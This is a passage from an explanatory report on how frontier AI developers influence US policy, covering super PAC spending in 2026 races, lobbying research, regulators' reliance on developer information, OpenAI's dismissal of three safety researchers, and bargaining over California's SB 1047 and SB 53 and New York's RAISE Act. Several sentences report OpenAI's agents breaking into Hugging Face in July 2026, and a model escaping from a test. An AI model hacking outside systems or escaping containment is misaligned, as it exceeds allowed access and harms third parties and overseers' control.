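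Anthropic says that it restricted the use of its money, but the group that received it can use other donors' money for whatever Anthropic's can't fund. An executive's personal gift isn't a company decision, although a politician who receives help from OpenAI's president may not care much about the difference. Staff don't always agree with their executives. For example, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million, but that combines companies, executives and investors, so it doesn't show how much any developer chose to spend as a company.

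### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought most directly over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the seat. Leading the Future advertised against him, arguing in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First's super PACs then paid for ads supporting him.

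According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts support for Bores at $19 million. The totals differ mostly because they include different groups. A super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, which belongs to neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's network, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

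On 23 June 2026 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future did not target him in the same way. He told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company, and he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, but its money probably did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. WYSU reports that the group's advertising seems mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. The seat went from one supporter of AI regulation to another.

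The networks may have cared more about the other politicians who were watching than about the race itself. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning legislators not to regulate AI without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who tried. Before the result, Molly White, who researches the industry's political spending, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would hardly change federal policy, but that the winning side could use the victory as a threat.

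### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race, backing the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The table covers the competitive races with AI money that had a result by the morning after the election, when White (2026) reviewed them in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The table's South Carolina figure comes from Stan; White puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

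| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
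| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
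| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); Larsen's super PAC: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel beat Evans |

Not all of this money came from developers. White describes Alliance for a Better Future only as a conservative AI group, and tech workers back Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation. White also calculates that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, but that count is weak evidence about AI spending because most of the losing side's money was $64 million from the cryptocurrency industry in one Ohio Senate race.

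The losses also don't show that the spending had no effect. Nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans, and Republicans lost competitive seats across the country that night. A few hundred thousand dollars may have moved some votes, but not enough to save a candidate from a swing of that size. Public First's success in Colorado is likewise weak evidence that its spending worked, because it was on the Democratic side there.

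### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A group that backs likely winners can report a high success rate even if its money changes nothing. For example, if a group backs 45 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and five who have an even chance, it should expect about 45 of the 50 to win, a success rate of 90 percent. To measure the group's influence, a researcher would have to compare the results with forecasts made before it spent anything.

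In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry backed candidates who were likely to win. White found that 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by one of its advocacy groups already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. She thinks such groups back likely winners partly to improve their win record and partly to buy or reward loyalty. If loyalty is the aim, a donation to a safe incumbent might be useful even though it doesn't affect the election.

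### What the money bought

Political scientists have looked for decades for evidence that political contributions buy policy, with mixed results. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that if contributions reliably bought policy, companies with billions of dollars at stake would give far more than they do. The paper reviews about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, in which roughly three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. It concludes that legislators vote mostly according to their party, their own beliefs and their constituents' wishes, and that many donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

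That conclusion may fit Brockman's or Amodei's personal gifts better than Anthropic's $40 million, because a company has to justify its spending. The studies also predate super PACs. They cover donations to candidates, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars, while a super PAC can threaten to spend millions against a legislator. And they look for influence in votes, so they would miss a company that persuaded a committee to drop a clause before anyone voted on it.

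*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2014) discusses a different difficulty in studying lobbying, which is that companies decide when to lobby and do more of it when they have more to gain or lose. Anthropic's lobbying spending, for example, rose more than fourfold between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. It set another record in the next quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. Someone who simply compared spending with outcomes might conclude that lobbying brings a company trouble, when it was probably the other way around.

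It is easy to overestimate the influence of lobbying. Nvidia's lobbying grew about sevenfold in 2025, and the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents such changes as rewards for big spenders, but an administration that favoured exports for its own reasons might have made the same decision.

Some of the better-designed studies in de Figueiredo and Richter's review find that lobbying pays, particularly when a company or university wants a narrow benefit, such as a tax break or a grant, that few people notice or oppose. A broad law on frontier AI is harder to influence because it attracts public attention and developers oppose one another. By late June 2026, groups that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg. Anthropic's donations alone disprove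 the claim, made to POGO by the head of one safety group, that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

When rival companies fund opposing sides, their spending may partly cancel out. Neither can safely stop, even if the spending has little net effect, because the other would then spend unopposed. The spending doesn't cancel out entirely because both networks want Congress to hear from AI companies when it writes the rules, and groups without a wealthy backer can't buy the same attention.

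Congress had still passed no broad AI law by the summer of 2026. That suits Leading the Future, at least while states pass few strict laws of their own, but Congress stalls on most subjects even without AI companies' influence. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, where the results are public, but if a cautious legislator decided not to introduce a bill, neither election results nor lobbying reports would show it.

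## Supplying officials with evidence, expertise and staff

Once a developer has officials' attention, it often gives them information and labour, which legislators and regulators are short of. Spending figures show how much the developer paid to reach officials but don't capture this help.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their job is to change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explain it by modelling lobbying as free help with a legislator's work. Legislators care about many subjects but have too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who shares one of a legislator's aims supplies research, draft amendments and news of what other members intend, so the legislator can do more on that subject.

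In a simple version of the model, an office has *T* hours of staff time a week to divide between AI and housing. A company then provides work worth *s* hours, which the office can use only on AI:

*hours on AI + hours on housing = T* without the company's help, and *T + s* with it.

If the office has 40 hours and spends 10 of them on AI, help worth another 10 hours would let it double its work on AI without taking time from housing. It could also move five of its own hours from AI to housing and still do 50 percent more work on AI than before. Either way, the office does more work on AI without anyone changing their mind. The company doesn't offer this help to opponents of its aims because they would have no use for it.

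The model may partly explain why studies of votes find so little influence. A legislator who already agreed with the company would have voted the same way without its help, but might not have had time to write the amendment. This kind of influence is hard to prove because the legislator can truthfully say the company never changed their view. Campaigners can give the same help, but a large company can afford to help more offices.

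Hall and Deardorff take the legislator's aims as given. That assumption fits taxation better than frontier AI, because most members take office with opinions about taxation, while many have not yet formed any about AI. The first company to explain the technology to a legislator may shape the aims it later helps that legislator pursue.

### Burying regulators in detail

US agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal and inviting public comments. They must consider the comments, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner argued that this procedure rewards participants who submit too much. A company only has to write 500 pages of technical detail once, but the agency and everyone who wants to respond have to read them. Groups with few staff drop out, and officials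 end up discussing the rule mostly with the industry. Wagner calls this "information capture", and it can happen even if all 500 pages are accurate.

### What only the developer knows

Officials who oversee frontier AI may have too little information. The developer has the model first, along with the results of its internal tests and the records of anything that went wrong. Dickinson argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and frontier AI meets all three conditions.

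Even a well-equipped government body can depend on a developer's word. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on its model GPT-5.5. It also said that outside testers it had brought in found that the launch version blocked every verified serious attempt to misuse it for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute therefore could not confirm OpenAI's claim, though it may well have been true.

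Independent evaluators also work with what developers let them see. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, spent a month in early 2026 assessing the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but SpaceX's AI division did not. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assures readers that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about the redactions, and METR has to trust that the companies showed it everything relevant.

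A developer can also share more than the law requires. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the two groups' report revealed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, though they called their investigation brief.

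### What interviews and news articles show

Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society how the AI industry influences US policy, then sorted the answers using a list of 15 mechanisms. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, or supply the measurements and default standards that officials adopt. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence over academics, and nine described "information management", which means selectively sharing, withholding or distorting information. Flooding officials with material, a separate mechanism on the list, was not among the six that experts named most often, so they seem to worry more about companies leaving information out than about companies supplying too much of it.

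The numbers measure how many experts mentioned a mechanism, not how often companies use it or how well it works. A well-known channel could rank above one that matters more but leaves no record. None of the experts were drawn from industry, so none spoke from experience of choosing what to tell officials.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of influence, from lobbying and private meetings to hyping technology and ignoring existing law, and coded 100 news articles for them. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to cover the negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances of the patterns in 89 of the articles. The most common justification, present in 16 percent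 of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The total depends heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and their lists of patterns matched exactly for 21 articles, partly for 44 and not at all for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on, so another team might have reached different final figures.

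Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and can't link the patterns to what regulators did. Some of the patterns, such as breaking copyright law, need not involve influence over officials. An instance also counts as capture in the two-part sense only if it changed policy and left the public worse off. The 249 instances are therefore best read as a catalogue of tactics, which is useful because it covers far more than lobbying and donations.

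### What businesses submit to regulators

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments sent to federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Removing short comments, mass-campaign letters and unreadable files left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source the remaining comments cited, and checked a sample by hand.

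Businesses' comments cited fewer sources than comments of the same length from any other kind of organisation. This is not what we would expect if businesses were trying to overwhelm regulators with evidence. The table gives the study's estimates for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, compared with businesses | Legal sources, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
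| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times | No clear difference |

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters made more than half of the self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. But 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

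In public comments, the one channel where everyone's submissions are open to inspection, universities and campaigners gave regulators plenty of material that they could check. These findings count against a simple reading of the interviews and news articles, in which officials hear only the industry's evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone show little sign of information capture, and add that companies calling for "evidence-based" policy provided rather little evidence in writing.

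The study is a limited test of Wagner's theory because the theory concerns total volume, whereas the comparison holds length constant. A company could still overwhelm the agency with a very long comment that has few citations. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, and trade associations often speak for them too. A company may send a short statement and leave the legal argument to its association.

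Citations are also a poor measure of what a frontier developer knows. An unpublished test result described in a developer's comment may be information that nobody else can give the agency, but the study does not count it as evidence if the developer cites no source. The "business" category covers every kind of company that commented, so the average may not represent the few that train frontier models. Agenda-setting can also happen before the comment period opens, when officials decide which questions to ask.

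Better evidence in a comment doesn't guarantee a better rule. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect of comments because many of the proceedings had not led to a regulation. They cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued data and technical recommendations, which favours commenters with their own data. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. An agency may therefore discuss a developer's comment at length without conceding anything to the developer.

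### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Developers' safety research is among the most useful information they give officials, but Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that it can also steer officials away from binding rules. They focus on evaluations, which developers use to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, under which a given test result triggers a given safeguard, but describe the science of testing as too young to write into law. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California that the science's "nascency" was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had used similar language to the US government in 2023.

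On this account, the remedy for immature science is more research, which the companies help pay for. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI partly fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has paid academics to develop tests. Governments have set up institutes that test models with the companies' cooperation. The British institute often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge fear that such bodies may end up reassuring the public about a system the companies still run. They compare this arrangement to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

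The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar charge against the testing agreements that the US government signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It contrasts the industry's enthusiasm for those agreements with its opposition to SB 1047, which would have made some duties compulsory.

Officials can also adopt a developer's description of its own technique. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own outputs against a written list of principles. According to Yew and Judge, the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" the AI follows those principles. A training method makes this more likely but can't ensure it.

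The best reply starts from Yew and Judge's concession that a technique can serve a company's political interests and still protect people. The two claims about testing can also both be true, because a test may be good enough to warn a company that a model needs stronger safeguards but too unreliable to use in deciding whether to fine the company. Amodei's point was more than an excuse, since the British institute's trouble with GPT-5.5 suggests that testing still had serious gaps in 2026.

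Voluntary testing has also made government oversight easier to introduce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, the administration gave the same body the job of reviewing new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Without the earlier testing, the government would have had to start from nothing. Similarly, developers invented safety frameworks as a voluntary measure, and California later made them a legal duty.

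Yew and Judge could answer that California's law, SB 53, shows what they fear, because the state adopted a form of regulation that the companies had designed. That seems right about the law's content, but the passage of a binding law undercuts their stronger claim that voluntary safety work keeps binding rules away. When a company argues that testing is too immature for detailed rules, its behaviour while the science matures is a better guide to its sincerity than the argument itself. It should at least support disclosure, which would help the science improve. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, although it gave up little by doing so.

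### Moving between government and developers

A government that wants to check developers' claims needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a developer or will later. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes how Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the British institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Critics call such movement the "revolving door".

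Politicians also move between government and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he had left office. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser and shareholder at the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk worked in the White House in early 2025 while he controlled xAI.

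Birhane and colleagues counted ten revolving-door instances in a sample of 100 news articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four of the ten involved officials who owned part of a company while in office. Ten instances can't show how common the practice is, particularly because news stories are more likely to cover an ex-minister's new job than an engineer's.

Hiring former officials can affect policy because officials who hope for a job may go easy on a future employer, and those who have left may still have friends in government. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

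That result fits Sunak's situation better than Wang's. Companies hire safety researchers mainly for technical skill, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Wang did OpenAI any favours while in government. But a researcher who moves from a testing body to a developer knows how the government tests models, and the developer could use that knowledge to make its models safer or just to make them pass the tests.

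Banning officials from moving to AI companies would leave governments more dependent on what companies tell them, because few experts would accept a public job that ruled out most of their later job options. Wei and colleagues instead suggest better pay and working conditions for regulators, and stricter reviews of conflicts of interest. Higher pay would help governments keep their experts, though probably not when a frontier developer makes its best offer.

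### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, where he studied whether AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

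OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

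The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can check what a model is doing. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior colleagues supported the work.

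Wang, whose account does not involve METR, says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest models.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has an ordinary reason to punish careless handling of secrets, and privacy may limit what it can say about former employees. But its statements leave METR's role unclear. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to contacts with METR, yet NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that this work was part of it. METR declined to comment. Korbak and colleagues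 say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, Korbak could have broken what OpenAI understood to be a rule without knowing that it existed. The messages themselves and the policies in force when he sent them would resolve much of the dispute.

The dismissals could reduce what outsiders learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An evaluator depends on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, and employees who don't know what they may say are likely to say less. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though nobody has measured how many. They also feared OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to end its work with METR.

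On 12 September, before the dismissals, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers want OpenAI to keep that promise and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations and still intends to bring in outside evaluators. Clear rules would protect employees who follow them, but OpenAI would still write the rules and could still withdraw evaluators' access, unless a law on mandatory audits gave evaluators a right to it.

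## Bargaining over bill text in California and New York

California's legislature has twice put mandatory audits into a bill on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators removed the audits from the second, SB 53, before passing it in 2025. Bills leave a record of dated drafts, committee analyses and company letters, so anyone can trace a developer's written request through to the final text.

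### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to have a way to shut the model down, protect it against theft, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, before training began. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

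Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. Those maximums were $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Each company would have written its own plan, as under SB 53, but SB 1047 would have let a court decide that the plan fell short of reasonable care.

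### Anthropic's requests

Earlier drafts were stricter. They created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and let the state seek large penalties before anyone was harmed.

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted California to punish companies for catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Until something went wrong, the state would mainly enforce honesty about the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that detailed rules were premature. It said its leaders had spent months on their own safety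 policy, yet the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill, describes the changes. Several of them follow Anthropic's letter closely. The state could now seek penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments also removed references to perjury and a rule that would have made cloud companies and developers charge uniform prices. Anthropic had objected that nobody could list every test before a training run lasting months, and under the amended bill, developers would record their tests before release instead.

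Anthropic had also asked for a clause making the quality of a company's plan a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. The final bill has such a clause, which tells courts to consider how the plan compares with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Developers' own plans would therefore have helped set the legal standard. If every developer had written a weaker plan, each plan would still have compared well with the others, although the comparison was only one of four factors, none of them conclusive.

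Other requests succeeded only in part or failed. Lawmakers removed the Frontier Model Division but moved its main powers to an existing agency, which could now issue binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have issued guidance. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. It still required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and its whistleblower protections still covered contractors. Anthropic was unusually open about wanting to narrow those protections. Local News Matters (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the protections in long letters to lawmakers.

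In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged the new text about halfway between the original bill and its own version. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

Other organizations besides Anthropic also asked for changes. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) had written to Wiener on 8 August to defend open-source developers, who share their models for others to modify. The amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on retraining an existing model. This helped open-source developers, but the threshold was also close to one Anthropic had proposed. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said that the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for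 the open-source community. The state budget may also have influenced the amendments, since KQED reported that California faced a massive deficit, a reason to avoid creating a new state body.

Ari Kagan, co-founder of an AI company and a co-sponsor of the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that the amendments weakened the bill by removing the Frontier Model Division, though he still wanted it to pass.

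### Outright opposition and the veto

Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill required companies to meet nonexistent testing standards and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Anthropic also thought the science was immature, but concluded that the state should leave the content of safety plans to companies.

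OpenAI (2024) sent its letter of opposition on 21 August. The company argued that catastrophic risks were a national security matter for the federal government, and that state rules would drive engineers and companies out of California. It proposed no changes to the text. Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) that Wiener replied that the company did not criticise a single provision. The letter came six days after the amendments, so it can't have caused them. But OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, and what the company said in those conversations is not on record.

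The bill passed its final Senate vote 29–9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

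A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on the largest companies. If the narrow scope had been his decisive objection in 2024, he should have objected again. He may have thought that a narrow scope mattered less in a disclosure law, or he may have given the burden on companies more weight in 2024 than he indicated in his message. Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress had also asked him to reject the 2024 bill if it passed the Assembly in its existing form, as OpenAI noted in its letter.

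### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The new bill contained no shutdown requirement, no standard of reasonable care and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Most of the differences between SB 1047 and the final law were therefore in place before companies began bargaining over the new text. Wharton describes the omissions as concessions to industry that gave the bill a better chance of survival.

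In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by adding annual audits of whether developers followed their own plans (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The audits would start in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee presented the audits as a recommendation of the expert working group, so the group's advice can't explain why they were later dropped.

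By September, legislators had narrowed the bill in 13 ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covered. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

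This is unusually direct evidence of influence because the legislature's staff explained the changes, but it doesn't show which developer asked for which change. Two groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. All five represent many companies, and no frontier developer is listed under its own name.

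One of the changes bears on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which state officials said did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The July 2025 draft required developers to report any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". The September text covered only death or bodily injury. The earlier wording might have covered the breach if a model that escaped from a test counted as out of control and Hugging Face's losses counted as damage. The committee listed the narrower incident categories among its responses to the opposition, so the gap is less likely to have been a pure oversight, although the drafters may not have foreseen this kind of case.

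In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to require wider disclosure. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had said AI companies should be required to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Some changes in 2025 did not favour developers. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September text lowered the number to 50. The September text also required developers to "comply with" their frameworks, words that do not appear in the committee's July summary of the same duty.

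Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the narrowed text. It wanted more detail about tests and safeguards, and a power for regulators to update the rules, which were two of the areas where legislators had just narrowed the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had been ambivalent about SB 1047 because precise testing rules would soon be out of date. He liked SB 53's lighter treatment of small companies because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

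The law also lacks the stronger incentive for safety, such as liability for catastrophes, that Anthropic had called essential a year earlier. In its August 2024 letter, the company warned that transparency alone would let developers declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 fines a company that breaks its own plan but creates no new liability for harm, as the lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.

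OpenAI instead argued against duplicate rules in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, proposed that California presume a developer compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice, according to PYMNTS, and wanted agreements with the federal AI testing centre to count too. The September text met a small part of this request by letting the state's emergency office designate federal rules that developers could follow when reporting incidents, but it gave no credit for signing the European code.

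### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, later became a target of AI campaign money. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave them 72 hours to report incidents, and applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on computing. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties of 10 and 30 percent would have come to the same amounts for a $100 million model.

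In New York, a governor can negotiate changes with the legislature as a condition of signing a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed amendment in March 2026. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and, unlike California, created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The amended act matches California's SB 53 on what developers must do and is somewhat stricter about reporting and supervision.

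These changes are harder to attribute than California's, because a governor and legislative leaders can agree on them without publishing successive drafts. Developers wanted states to have similar rules, and California's law provided a text that some had already accepted. Hochul may also have wanted uniformity for her own reasons.

### How far the texts can prove influence

The table lists the main changes. "Opponents" are the business groups in the committee's September 2025 analysis, which does not link individual groups to specific changes.

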